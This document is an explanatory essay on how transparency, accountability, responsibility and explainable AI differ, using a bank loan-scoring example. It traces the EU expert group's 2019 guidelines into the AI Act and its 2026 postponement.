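# Transparency, accountability and responsibility in AI, and what explainable AI contributes to them

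## What transparency, accountability, responsibility and explainable AI mean

Transparency, accountability and responsibility are principles that governments, expert groups and companies invoke when they set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of techniques that make a model's workings or outputs understandable to people. The four terms often appear in the same guideline, but they mean different things, and an organisation can satisfy one while failing the rest.

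In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2022) put the number of AI policy recommendations, guidelines and strategy reports at over 600. A 2019 study by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 such documents. *The ART Principles*, a set of 2026 course slides from the University of Edinburgh, reports that transparency appeared in 87% of them and "accountability/responsibility" in 71%. Because this tally combines accountability and responsibility, it does little to explain how they differ.

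A loan application can illustrate all four terms. A woman applies to a bank for a loan of €10,000. The bank gets her payment record from a credit bureau, a company that collects such records and sells them to lenders. The bank then runs her payment record, income and debts through a model that it licenses from a software firm, and the model returns a score of 540 out of 1,000. The bank lends only to people who score 600 or more, so it refuses her. The loan officer who signs the refusal letter sees only the score.

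### Transparency, and the part of it that explainable AI covers

Transparency means that information about a system, its data, its makers and its use is available to the people who need it. What counts as transparent depends on who those people are. The applicant needs to know that a model scored her and what lowered her score. The loan officer needs to know when to distrust a score. A financial supervisor, the public body that oversees banks, needs the error rates, the origin of the training data and the bank's reasons for setting the cutoff at 600. Publishing the model's source code would help the supervisor a little and the applicant hardly at all.

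The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019 and revised it in 2024. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that those who build or run AI systems should give people a general understanding of what the systems can and cannot do, and let them know when they are dealing with one. They should also give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it and, "where feasible and useful", explain the data, factors and logic behind an output in plain language, so that those affected can understand it. Only the explanation carries that qualification, which seems to allow for cases where a developer can give notice and the means of challenge but might not be able to explain the output.

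The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists a system's purpose, its known limitations, its designers' assumptions and its training methods among the matters for disclosure. States have to weigh disclosure against privacy, trade secrets, national security and the rights of third parties. According to the report, even a system's designers often have no ready access to the precise path by which it reached an outcome, so transparency becomes "a question of degree" in such cases.

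Explainable AI supplies one of these kinds of information, an account of how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. A developer can provide it by building an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read how it reaches its output, such as a scorecard that adds 80 points for five years in the same job and subtracts 120 for a missed payment. Alternatively, the developer can keep a complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate technique produces afterwards. A feature attribution would show how much each of the applicant's details contributed to her 540 points; a counterfactual explanation would state that with €3,000 less debt she would have reached 600. A post-hoc explanation may not match what the model did, and faithfulness is how closely the two match. The Council of Europe's drafters use the terms slightly differently, with "explainability" for why a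 system produced an output and "interpretability" for how it works, but they too treat both as only part of transparency. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the 540 points leaves out where the payment record came from, how often the model misjudges people like the applicant, who built it, and why the bank chose 600.

### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

A bank can publish information on its own, but accountability needs a second party. Mark Bovens gives the definition that fits AI best in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), where he was looking for a way to establish whether European Union institutions were accountable to anyone. Applying his definition to a private bank and its software is an extension, though nothing in it requires the actor to be public.

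The word, as Bovens recounts, comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. The direction has since reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. In the process the term also swelled. People came to use it for good governance in general, for openness, fairness, efficiency and a willingness to listen, until it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens leaves that broad sense aside, because nobody can check whether an official has it. His narrow sense describes a social relation, and an observer can go through it step by step:

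1. There is an actor, either a person or an organisation. In the example it is the bank.
2. There is a forum, the body to which the actor answers. Bovens's examples include a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court and an audit office. For the bank, take the financial supervisor.
3. The actor is under an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to that forum. The bank hands over figures on its refusals and gives its reasons for relying on the model. A press release about the bank's commitment to fairness would not do, since it addresses nobody in particular and the bank chooses what goes into it.
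4. The forum can ask questions, both about the adequacy of the information and about the legitimacy of the conduct. The supervisor might ask why the bank never tested the model on applicants who had recently moved house.
5. The forum can pass judgment, by approving the bank's practice or condemning it.
6. The actor may face consequences, such as a fine, an order to stop using the model, or the embarrassment of a public hearing.

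Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the last step, consequences. Some think reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences. He argues that the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He chose the softer word "consequences" over "sanctions" so that the definition would cover ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints. In many countries ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get results, often because a parliament or a minister acts on their findings.

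The narrow definition of accountability excludes several things that a bank might offer instead. Transparency gives a forum information but does not ensure that any forum will examine it. Consultation lets consumer groups comment on the model before launch, but they still have no standing to judge the bank afterwards. Control is broader than accountability, because a legislature can direct the bank's conduct through orders and incentives without asking it to justify anything. Bovens also places accountability after the fact, although an actor who expects questions later will often behave differently beforehand. A bank that expects an inspection, for example, keeps records and tests its model.

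Two complications in Bovens's account matter for AI. He calls one the problem of many eyes, because an actor usually faces several forums with different standards. He distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. A court would ask whether the refusal was lawful, the supervisor whether the bank manages its risks, and a consumer association whether the outcome was fair. The bank could satisfy any one of them and still disappoint the others. Bovens doubts that customers and interest groups are full forums, since they often lack the power to judge or sanction.

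The other is the problem of many hands, a phrase he takes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. So many people contribute to an organisation's conduct, and so many of them leave before the results appear, that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens describes the result as an interplay between "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The 540 points passed through the hands of the credit bureau, the software firm's engineers, the bank's data team and the committee that set the cut-off. He lists four ways for a forum to proceed:

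- It can hold the organisation itself to account, which spares it the search for individuals.
- It can start at the top and let the chief executive answer for everyone below.
- It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which is quick and usually unjust.
- It can judge each person on what that person contributed, which is the fairest course and takes the most detailed information.

Only the last of these depends heavily on knowing how the model was built. A supervisor can fine the bank as a company without understanding the software.

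### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsibility" is the least precise of these terms, partly because many languages do not separate it from accountability. Bovens observed that French, Portuguese, Spanish, German, Dutch and Japanese did not make exactly the same distinction as English. French is one of the two official languages of the OECD's recommendation, so the problem affects the recommendation's own text. In its commentary on the fifth principle, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, the OECD acknowledges that accountability, responsibility and liability have different meanings across cultures and languages.

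An error in the loan example helps distinguish four senses of responsibility. Suppose the credit bureau added a stranger's missed payment to the applicant's record, and she was denied the loan as a result.

Responsibility can mean a duty that exists before anything goes wrong. Somebody at the bank had the job of checking incoming records, and would have had that duty even if nothing had gone wrong. Much of the writing on "responsible AI" uses the word in this sense. The Council of Europe's drafters, for example, want states to ensure that those in charge of AI systems consider the risks and act to prevent them.

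The bureau's mix-up caused the low score, so the bureau was responsible in the causal sense. The OECD's commentary defines responsibility in roughly this way, as a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and adds that the word can also carry ethical or moral expectations. An actor can cause an outcome without being at fault. The clerk who merged the two files, for example, may have followed every instruction correctly.

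Moral blame requires more than causation. Bovens illustrates this with a financial scandal at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where it made a substantial difference whether a person had ordered the secret accounts, condoned the unofficial deposits, or merely processed data as a statistician. In the loan case, a manager who had read a dozen complaints about the bureau and filed them away would deserve more blame than the clerk. Some philosophers argue that when a system learns from data, there can be nobody who is morally to blame for what it does, a problem they call the responsibility gap.

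Finally, legal liability concerns who bears the adverse legal consequences of an action or a failure to act. The bank can be liable as a company even if no single employee deserves blame, because corporate liability allows a court to hold the company liable without deciding which individual was at fault.

Four parties can thus be responsible for one refusal in different senses: an employee because of their duties, the bureau because it caused the refusal, a manager because they are to blame, and the bank because it is legally liable. When a company says it "takes responsibility" for its AI, it may be promising to appoint someone, to admit a causal role, to apologise or to pay, and these promises commit it to very different things. Accountability is one way people work out which sense of responsibility applies. The political scientist Johan Olsen, in a passage that appears in *An Interactionist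 View of Accountability*, wrote that it involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" before anyone applies standards or sanctions.

### Dignum's ART principles

The ART principles are the best-known attempt to combine accountability, responsibility and transparency into one framework for AI. Dignum (2017) proposed them as design principles in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers commonly describe AI systems as autonomous, interactive and adaptable, and she wanted engineers to build in the ART principles alongside those properties.

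She defines accountability as the need to explain and justify decisions and actions to the partners, users and others "with whom the system interacts". For a system to be accountable, "decisions must be derivable from, and explained by, the decision-making algorithms used". The system also needs to represent the moral values and social norms that hold where it operates, so that it can relate its decisions to them.

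Responsibility refers to "the role of people themselves" and to AI systems' ability to answer for a decision and identify errors or unexpected results. As more parties become involved, there must be ways to link a system's decisions to the fair use of data and to what each party did.

Transparency is the need to "describe, inspect and reproduce" the mechanisms by which AI systems make decisions and learn, together with the governance of the data they use or create.

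Bovens and Dignum both describe accountability in terms of explaining and justifying, but they differ on who or what does the explaining. For Bovens it is a person or an organisation, while in Dignum's definition it is partly a capacity of the software. In the loan example, Dignum's 2017 definition requires the scoring model to be able to give grounds for the 540 points. Bovens's definition requires the bank to appear before someone who can question it and impose consequences. A bank could meet much of Dignum's requirement by licensing a better model, but not Bovens's, because questioning, judgment and consequences have no counterpart in software, which cannot be fined or lose a reputation.

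The contrast is only partial. In the same 2017 paper, Dignum called for training, codes of conduct and legislation, and asked who would be to blame if a self-driving car hurt a pedestrian, listing the car itself as one possibility. Her slightly later article *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, connects accountability with liability and says more firmly that the car "is not accountable, it is an artefact". But she also asked there for algorithms that would let AI systems reason about and justify their decisions "based on principles of accountability", so both ideas remain. By 2022 she had shifted the emphasis to people. She wrote that responsible AI requires more of the people and organisations involved, who answer both for what the application does and for their decision to use AI in that setting, and that it does not transfer responsibility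 from owners to their machines.

Others side with Bovens. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, divides accountability into answerability and auditability and holds that the humans involved must justify decisions. The University of Edinburgh slides keep Dignum's acronym but define accountability, its first letter, in terms of an actor, a forum and consequences. They also cite Air Canada's failed argument that its customer chatbot was a separate legal entity.

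Still, Dignum's early definition covers a problem that Bovens had no reason to consider in 2007. Bovens could assume that an official who had to explain a decision was able to, because a person had made it for reasons. A bank that uses an opaque model may be required to explain to its supervisor why it refused an application, and be unable to. The capacity that Dignum described is a precondition for one of Bovens's steps, and the only mistake is to treat it as the whole relation.

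### How the terms come apart in the loan

Because the four terms describe different things, each can be present where another is missing.

Suppose the bank publishes everything: the model's code, its numerical weights and a description of the training data. The applicant's nephew, who writes software, finds that the model deducts 70 points from anyone who has changed address three times in two years. The applicant writes to the bank and gets no reply, and no public body has authority over the matter. The model is about as transparent as a model can be, but nobody answers for it. Longer documentation does not solve this. Amsterdam has published 58 pages on the algorithm behind its automated parking control, and the Edinburgh slides still include a question for students about what happens if a step goes wrong. Publication might lead a journalist or a member of parliament to take up the applicant's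 case, which would provide a forum of sorts, but she cannot count on it.

In another case, the supervisor has full powers, but the model consists of several thousand decision rules that neither the bank nor its supplier can make sense of. When summoned, the bank admits that it cannot explain the refusal. It can still explain why it bought the model, how it tested it, what error rate it accepted and who approved the cut-off. If those answers are poor, the supervisor can order it to stop using the model. The bank can be held accountable here without explainable AI, because the supervisor is judging its decision to rely on the model. The applicant benefits less, since she may learn that the bank was careless but never learn whether her own 540 points were a mistake.

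An explanation can also be complete and useless. The refusal letter says that the missed payment in March took 120 points off her score. This accurately describes how the score was calculated, but the missed payment was a stranger's. She finds the error within a minute, yet the bank has no procedure for correcting scores and no court or ombudsman will hear her. She lacks redress, a way for a harmed person to have a decision corrected or compensated. XAI techniques cannot create redress, but they make it more valuable where it exists, because a person who knows which fact was wrong can contest it.

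The last arrangement is perhaps the most familiar in large organisations. The bank names a senior officer as responsible for AI, but the software firm treats the model's inputs as a trade secret, the data team reports to someone else, and she learns about the faulty records from a newspaper. She has a duty in advance that she cannot perform. If the supervisor then makes her take the blame, it will have settled the problem of many hands by choosing the person who was easiest to identify.

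### Where four frameworks place the words

International bodies have arranged the three terms differently. The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) in 2018. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) summarises the group's guidelines, which contain seven requirements. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The table compares these two documents with the OECD's recommendation and the Council of Europe's convention.

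| Framework | Transparency | Accountability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLEG guidelines (2019), in the European Commission's summary | A requirement of its own, with traceability and explanation | A requirement of its own, with auditability and redress | No separate requirement; part of accountability |
| OECD recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | Principle 1.3, with explainability | Principle 1.5, with traceability and risk management | No separate principle; only in phrases such as "responsible business conduct" |
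| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | One principle with explainability | One principle with responsibility | One principle with accountability |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Article 8, with oversight | Article 9, with responsibility | Article 9, with accountability |

Some of this is only a matter of classification, but parts of it change what a bank would have to do. Traceability means keeping records that let someone reconstruct how a system was developed and what it did. In the HLEG's list, it helps achieve transparency. The OECD moved it to accountability in the 2024 revision, as the most appropriate place, and tied it to "responses to inquiry". Under the HLEG's arrangement, the bank might treat its development log as one more thing to disclose, while under the OECD's it keeps the log so that it can answer any inquiries.

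The HLEG put the applicant's right to object under accountability, as part of redress, while the OECD and UNESCO deal with challenges to a decision under transparency. UNESCO is more concrete than the OECD. It states that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. A bank that checked itself only against the OECD's accountability principle could overlook its complaints procedure, although the OECD states that its principles belong together.

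Responsibility is the hardest of these terms to separate from the others. The HLEG, in a sentence reproduced in PANELFIT's *Accountability*, calls for mechanisms to ensure both responsibility and accountability "both before and after" a system is built and used. The phrase covers duty beforehand and blame afterwards without distinguishing them. In its commentary, the OECD describes accountability as an expectation that organisations will ensure their systems work properly and be able to demonstrate this, for example through documentation or by allowing audits. By Bovens's standard, this is mostly a duty in advance with documentation added, because it specifies no forum to question the bank and no consequence if the answers are bad.

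UNESCO and the Council of Europe are more definite about who is answerable. UNESCO's text requires that it always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to physical persons or existing legal entities, and the word "existing" makes an argument like Air Canada's hard to defend. The Council of Europe's explanatory report calls for "clear lines of responsibility" and the ability to trace decisions to specific individuals or entities. It also comes closest to Bovens's full relation. It lists courts, administrative procedures, and civil and criminal liability among the means of making people answerable, and under Article 8 it mentions the supervisory and data protection authorities that could act as forums. The report treats the two articles as inseparable, on the grounds that people can assign responsibility more easily once they understand how a system works.

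Of the four texts, only the convention is a treaty that can bind states, and it is not yet in force. According to Wahl's eucrim article, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, five states must ratify it first, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. Even once in force, the convention would not automatically give the applicant a claim against her bank, because it lets each state choose its measures and rely on existing laws. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act.

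## The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines and their passage into the AI Act

On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. EU legislators later turned several of the group's requirements into legal duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of what the group had put under transparency became law for high-risk systems. Parts of accountability also became law, mostly under other names, but the Act never defines accountability.

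### How the group wrote the guidelines

The European Commission announced a strategy for AI in April 2018 and appointed the HLEG that June. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the drafting in detail. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, had coordinated the group at the Commission. The 52 members came from 28 countries and included academics, company employees and representatives of consumers and workers. The Commission asked them to write ethical guidelines for people who build or use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment. Proposals for new laws belonged in the recommendations, which the group published in June 2019.

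The Commission wanted a single European text because Denmark, Finland, Germany and the UK had begun work on their own, and a company that sold software across the EU could not easily tell whose ethical rules to follow. Existing principles were also abstract, so the Commission asked the group to work out what a developer should do to ensure human autonomy, or what a bank should do to make its use of a model transparent.

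The HLEG released a first version, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 18 December 2018. It had two components, five principles and ten requirements. A six-week consultation drew more than 500 comments, and representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting in January. Smuha reports that some of the comments were irreconcilable. People disagreed, as did the group's own members, about whether the text should discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match humans across most kinds of task. Some readers found the draft too negative about AI, and others too optimistic.

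The final version has three components, four principles and seven requirements. Much of the reduction came from merging requirements, such as robustness with safety, and privacy with data governance. The group dropped the principle of beneficence, or doing good, and added a requirement on societal and environmental well-being. The draft had also included a plan to let organisations formally sign up to the guidelines, which would at least have shown the public who had committed to them. The final text leaves organisations to decide whether to use the guidelines.

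### What the guidelines ask for

According to the group, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines focus on ethics and robustness and leave lawfulness to existing law. Robustness is both technical and social, since a well-meant system can still do harm in the setting where people use it.

The group derived four principles from human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability requires organisations to be open about a system's purpose and capabilities and, as far as possible, to be able to explain decisions to the people affected. The group included it for reasons of accountability, because people cannot properly contest a decision if they cannot find out how an organisation reached it. The group accepted that some models cannot always be explained. It recommended other measures for those models, such as keeping records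 and allowing audits, and said the effort should match the harm that a wrong output could cause.

The seven requirements cover human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Smuha lists three items under transparency and four under accountability.

Traceability is the record-keeping part of transparency. An organisation documents a system's data, how people gathered and labelled it, and which algorithms the system used. If the bank in the loan example had kept these records, it could have traced the applicant's low score to a stranger's missed payment.

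The group's concept of explainability covers more than XAI techniques can supply. It includes the technical process that led to an output and the human decisions around it: why the organisation uses the system, how it designed it, and how much weight the output carries. The group said that people whose lives a system significantly affects should be able to demand an explanation, and that explanations should suit what the recipient knows, whether that is an applicant or a regulator. It acknowledged that a model that is easier to explain may be less accurate, but did not settle how developers should choose between explainability and accuracy. Sabine Köszegi, a member from the Technical University of Vienna, told journalists that the work had above all shown how much research the problem still needed.

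Communication means that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and, in some cases, be able to ask for a human instead. Organisations should also tell users what the system can and cannot do, including how accurate it is.

Auditability, which the guidelines list under accountability, means that somebody can assess the algorithms, data and design process. The group wanted systems that affect fundamental rights to be open to independent audit, though a company would not have to publish its trade secrets. In Bovens's terms, auditors could serve as a forum, but the guidelines give them no power over a company that fails an audit.

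Under the item on negative impacts, organisations should identify, report and reduce the harm their systems may do. This includes assessing impacts before and during use, and protecting whistle-blowers, trade unions and others who raise concerns. If a member of the bank's data team notices that the model marks down people who often move house, she should be able to report it without risking her job.

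Trade-offs arise when requirements conflict. For example, deleting applicants' ethnic origin protects their privacy but makes it harder to check whether a model disadvantages one ethnic group. The expert group asked organisations to identify such conflicts, give reasons for their choice, record it and keep it under review. If no ethically acceptable compromise exists, the system should not go ahead in that form, which is one of the few cases where the guidelines would have a company abandon a product.

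The guidelines cover redress in the least detail. Organisations should provide accessible ways to put things right when a system treats someone unjustly, with particular attention to vulnerable people. The guidelines do not specify who should hear a complaint or what that person may order.

Responsibility appears only within the accountability requirement and has no items of its own. Elsewhere the group suggests that an organisation appoint someone in charge of AI ethics or set up an ethics board. That would assign a duty but leave open who bears the consequences when the bank wrongly refuses a loan.

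### The dispute over red lines

The sharpest criticism came from a member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He told journalists that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had been asked to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two men organised workshops and proposed several: research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry members then pressed for the term to be removed. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and refers to concerns and tensions that an organisation should weigh.

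Metzinger used the term "ethics washing" for companies engaging in ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation. He accused governments of something similar when they convene ethics panels instead of regulating.

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobbying associations brought the total to 26, half the group. They also counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, a group member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times while the group had no academic specialist in data protection.

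These figures show that industry had a strong position, but not who removed the words. The evidence on that is testimony from members on one side. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, as the main opponent of the term, and Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Bergmann helped draft the red lines, which also makes it harder to describe the dispute as companies against ethicists. So does a quarrel about long-term risks, such as AI that escapes human control. Two academics, Virginia Dignum (who proposed the ART principles) and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, reportedly threatened to leave the group if a section on those risks stayed in. The group reduced it to a footnote.

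Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *Expert commentary*. He found them vague and thought that they covered up the difficulties of explainability with rhetoric, but he knew of nothing comparable from the United States or China. He also objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI" in the title, because only people can be trustworthy and a dishonest company with robust technology will just be better at being dishonest. AlgorithmWatch and members of a Swiss research task force had criticized the same phrase during the consultation, in a comment on the draft published as *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*.

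Smuha argues for a negotiated, voluntary text. Philosophers can formulate a principle such as human autonomy, but turning it into steps for a developer also takes engineers, lawyers, the organisations that run the systems, and the workers and consumers affected by them. On this view, companies took part because they knew how the systems worked. She recognises that a voluntary document could become an empty public relations exercise, and presents the practical assessment list as the group's protection against that. The guidelines also supplemented existing law, and the December draft explicitly stated that the group did not intend them to deter new legislation.

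Later events count against the strongest form of Metzinger's charge. In April 2021, two years after the guidelines, the Commission proposed a binding law, so the ethical debate did not prevent regulation. It is harder to tell whether the debate delayed regulation. According to Klöver and Fanta, in November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of possible laws because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines.

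His narrower complaint, that some uses should have been non-negotiable, looks stronger in hindsight, because legislators later set some of the limits that the group had not. The AI Act bans social scoring, restricts facial recognition without banning it altogether, and requires most AI systems that talk to people to be identifiable as AI. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, including autonomous weapons.

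### The self-assessment list

The guidelines ended with a list of questions that an organisation could use to check itself against the seven requirements. The group tested the list between 26 June and 1 December 2019. Organisations that registered could answer a survey, and the group held in-depth interviews with some of them to learn how the questions worked in different sectors. Anyone could post comments on the European Commission's online forum. In July 2020 the Commission published the group's revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), as a document and a prototype web tool.

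Under transparency, ALTAI asks whether an organisation can trace which data and which model or rules led to a particular decision. It also asks whether the organisation explains decisions to users and surveys them to check that they understand, and whether chatbot users know that they are not talking to a person. Under accountability, it asks whether independent third parties can audit the system, whether the organisation has considered an ethics review board, and whether people the system may harm can obtain redress.

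These questions are useful, and the one about surveying users is more demanding than it looks, because many companies can produce an explanation but far fewer check whether anyone understood it. A bank that answered the redress question honestly would have found that it had no procedure for correcting scores.

But organisations use ALTAI to assess themselves. They don't have to show the answers to anyone outside, and they face no penalty for answering "no" to every question. The group had warned in its draft that trustworthy AI was not about ticking boxes, but a self-assessment can easily become a box-ticking exercise when the people who fill it in also want to launch the product. By Bovens's definition, ALTAI is preparation for accountability, since it helps an actor assemble the answers that a forum might later ask for.

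### How the requirements entered the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It distinguishes providers, which develop or market AI systems, from deployers, which use them in their work. In the loan example, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The Act's duties depend on a system's risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk systems are allowed but have the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, exam marking or credit scoring (Annex III of the Act), or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot (Annex I). Some other systems have only disclosure duties, and most have none.

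The guidelines appear by name in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons. Recital 7 says that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists the group's seven "requirements" but weakens them to "non-binding ethical principles". Recitals create no duties, so any requirements that became binding are in the Act's articles.

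| Item in the 2019 guidelines | Closest counterpart in the AI Act | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Technical documentation (Article 11) and automatic logs (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Explainability | Outputs that deployers and human overseers can interpret (Articles 13 and 14) | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Communication | Notice that a person is dealing with AI (Article 50); instructions on capabilities and limits (Article 13) | Providers of interactive systems; providers of high-risk systems |
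| Auditability | A check before sale that the system complies (Article 43) | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Reporting of negative impacts | Risk management (Article 9) and reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Trade-offs | A record of technical trade-offs in the documentation (Annex IV) | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Redress | A complaint to a supervisory authority (Article 85) | None for providers or deployers |

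Article 11 requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system and to keep it up to date. The documentation covers the system's purpose, its main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and the test results. It is meant for national authorities and the bodies that certify products, and the article gives a rejected loan applicant no right to see it. This is transparency towards a forum, and it keeps the group's idea of traceability almost unchanged.

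Article 13 requires the provider to design the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, when it is likely to fail and how people should oversee it. The instructions must describe the system's capacity to explain its output, but only "where applicable". The Act does not prescribe a technique, so the software firm could meet Article 13 with an interpretable scorecard, or with a complex model and a post-hoc explanation good enough for loan officers to work with. The Act sets no separate test of whether such an explanation is faithful to the model.

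Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system. It also requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. XAI techniques have their clearest legal use in this article, since a loan officer who sees only a score of 540 has little basis for deciding whether to override it.

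Checking whether human oversight works is difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the dilemma for authorities. They can use a checklist, which takes little time or money but may show only that someone has the title of overseer. Or they can test whether real overseers catch real errors, which takes more of both and must be repeated when the setting changes. Awareness of a bias is also a weaker standard than resistance to it, since a loan officer could know about automation bias and still approve every recommendation the model makes.

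Article 50 applies well beyond high-risk systems. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Deployers that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are deepfakes, and deployers that use AI to recognise people's emotions must inform those people. These duties cover the part of communication that is easiest to provide and easiest for an outsider to check, and none of them requires an explanation of how a system works.

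Some of the 2019 guidelines stayed voluntary. Recital 165 encourages providers of systems that are not high-risk to adopt voluntary codes of conduct based on the high-risk rules. A company whose system recommends films, for example, could ignore nearly all of the guidelines without breaking the Act. The Act also leaves the involvement of affected people in design, and most of the group's requirement on environmental well-being, to voluntary codes.

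### Accountability without a definition

Article 3 of the Act defines dozens of terms, including "provider", "deployer" and "serious incident", but not "accountability". Recital 27 briefly explains each of the other six principles but not this one. The articles use the word most concretely in Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have an "accountability framework" setting out the responsibilities of management and staff. Responsibility here means a duty assigned in advance, and the framework operates entirely inside the company.

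The missing definition matters less because the Act contains most of Bovens's accountability relation without using the name. The provider is the actor, with a duty to document and justify its choices, and national market surveillance authorities are the forum. They can demand the documentation, judge it, order corrections and withdraw a system from the market. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a bank, the authority is normally the financial supervisor that already oversees it.

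Auditability is one of two places where the Act's link to the guidelines is weaker. The HLEG wanted independent audits to be possible wherever a system affected fundamental rights, but for most of the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance before sale. Biometric systems are the only listed use that may require a check by an outside body. An authority can still investigate after sale if it has the staff and grounds to do so.

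The other is redress, which legislators enacted less fully than the group's other items under accountability. Anyone who believes someone has broken the Act can complain to an authority, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. But the Act does not entitle the loan applicant to a corrected score or to compensation. For those, she would have to rely on other law, such as data protection or product liability.

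### The delay of 2026

The high-risk rules, including Articles 11, 13 and 14, were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them a few days before that date. Reports give different dates for the decision because several are defensible. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, took its decision on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, which is the date it bears. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

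The timetable as of December 2026 is as follows:

- The ban on eight of the nine prohibited practices has applied since 2 February 2025.
- Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output.
- The ninth ban, on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.
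- The high-risk rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.
- They will apply to AI in the regulated products of Annex I from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14. Article 11 already let small and medium-sized companies document their systems in a simplified way, and the amendment extended this to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. It also softened a rule on training. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The training rule is legally separate from Article 14, but a bank that trains its loan officers less will find it harder to have them carry out the kind of oversight that Article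 14 envisages.

Legislators gave practical reasons for the delay. The Act relies on technical standards to turn its general duties into specifications that companies can test against, and a provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. Most of these standards were still unfinished in the summer of 2026, and several member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Union argued in the amending regulation that keeping the original date would raise costs by more than could be justified, and that countries might interpret the duties differently.

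This argument is reasonable for Article 13, because "sufficiently transparent" could mean many things, and without a standard the software firm would have to guess which meaning a supervisor had in mind. A forum also cannot question anyone until it has been set up. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that companies would be mistaken to treat the amendment as a general pause, since it moves some dates and leaves much of the Act in place.

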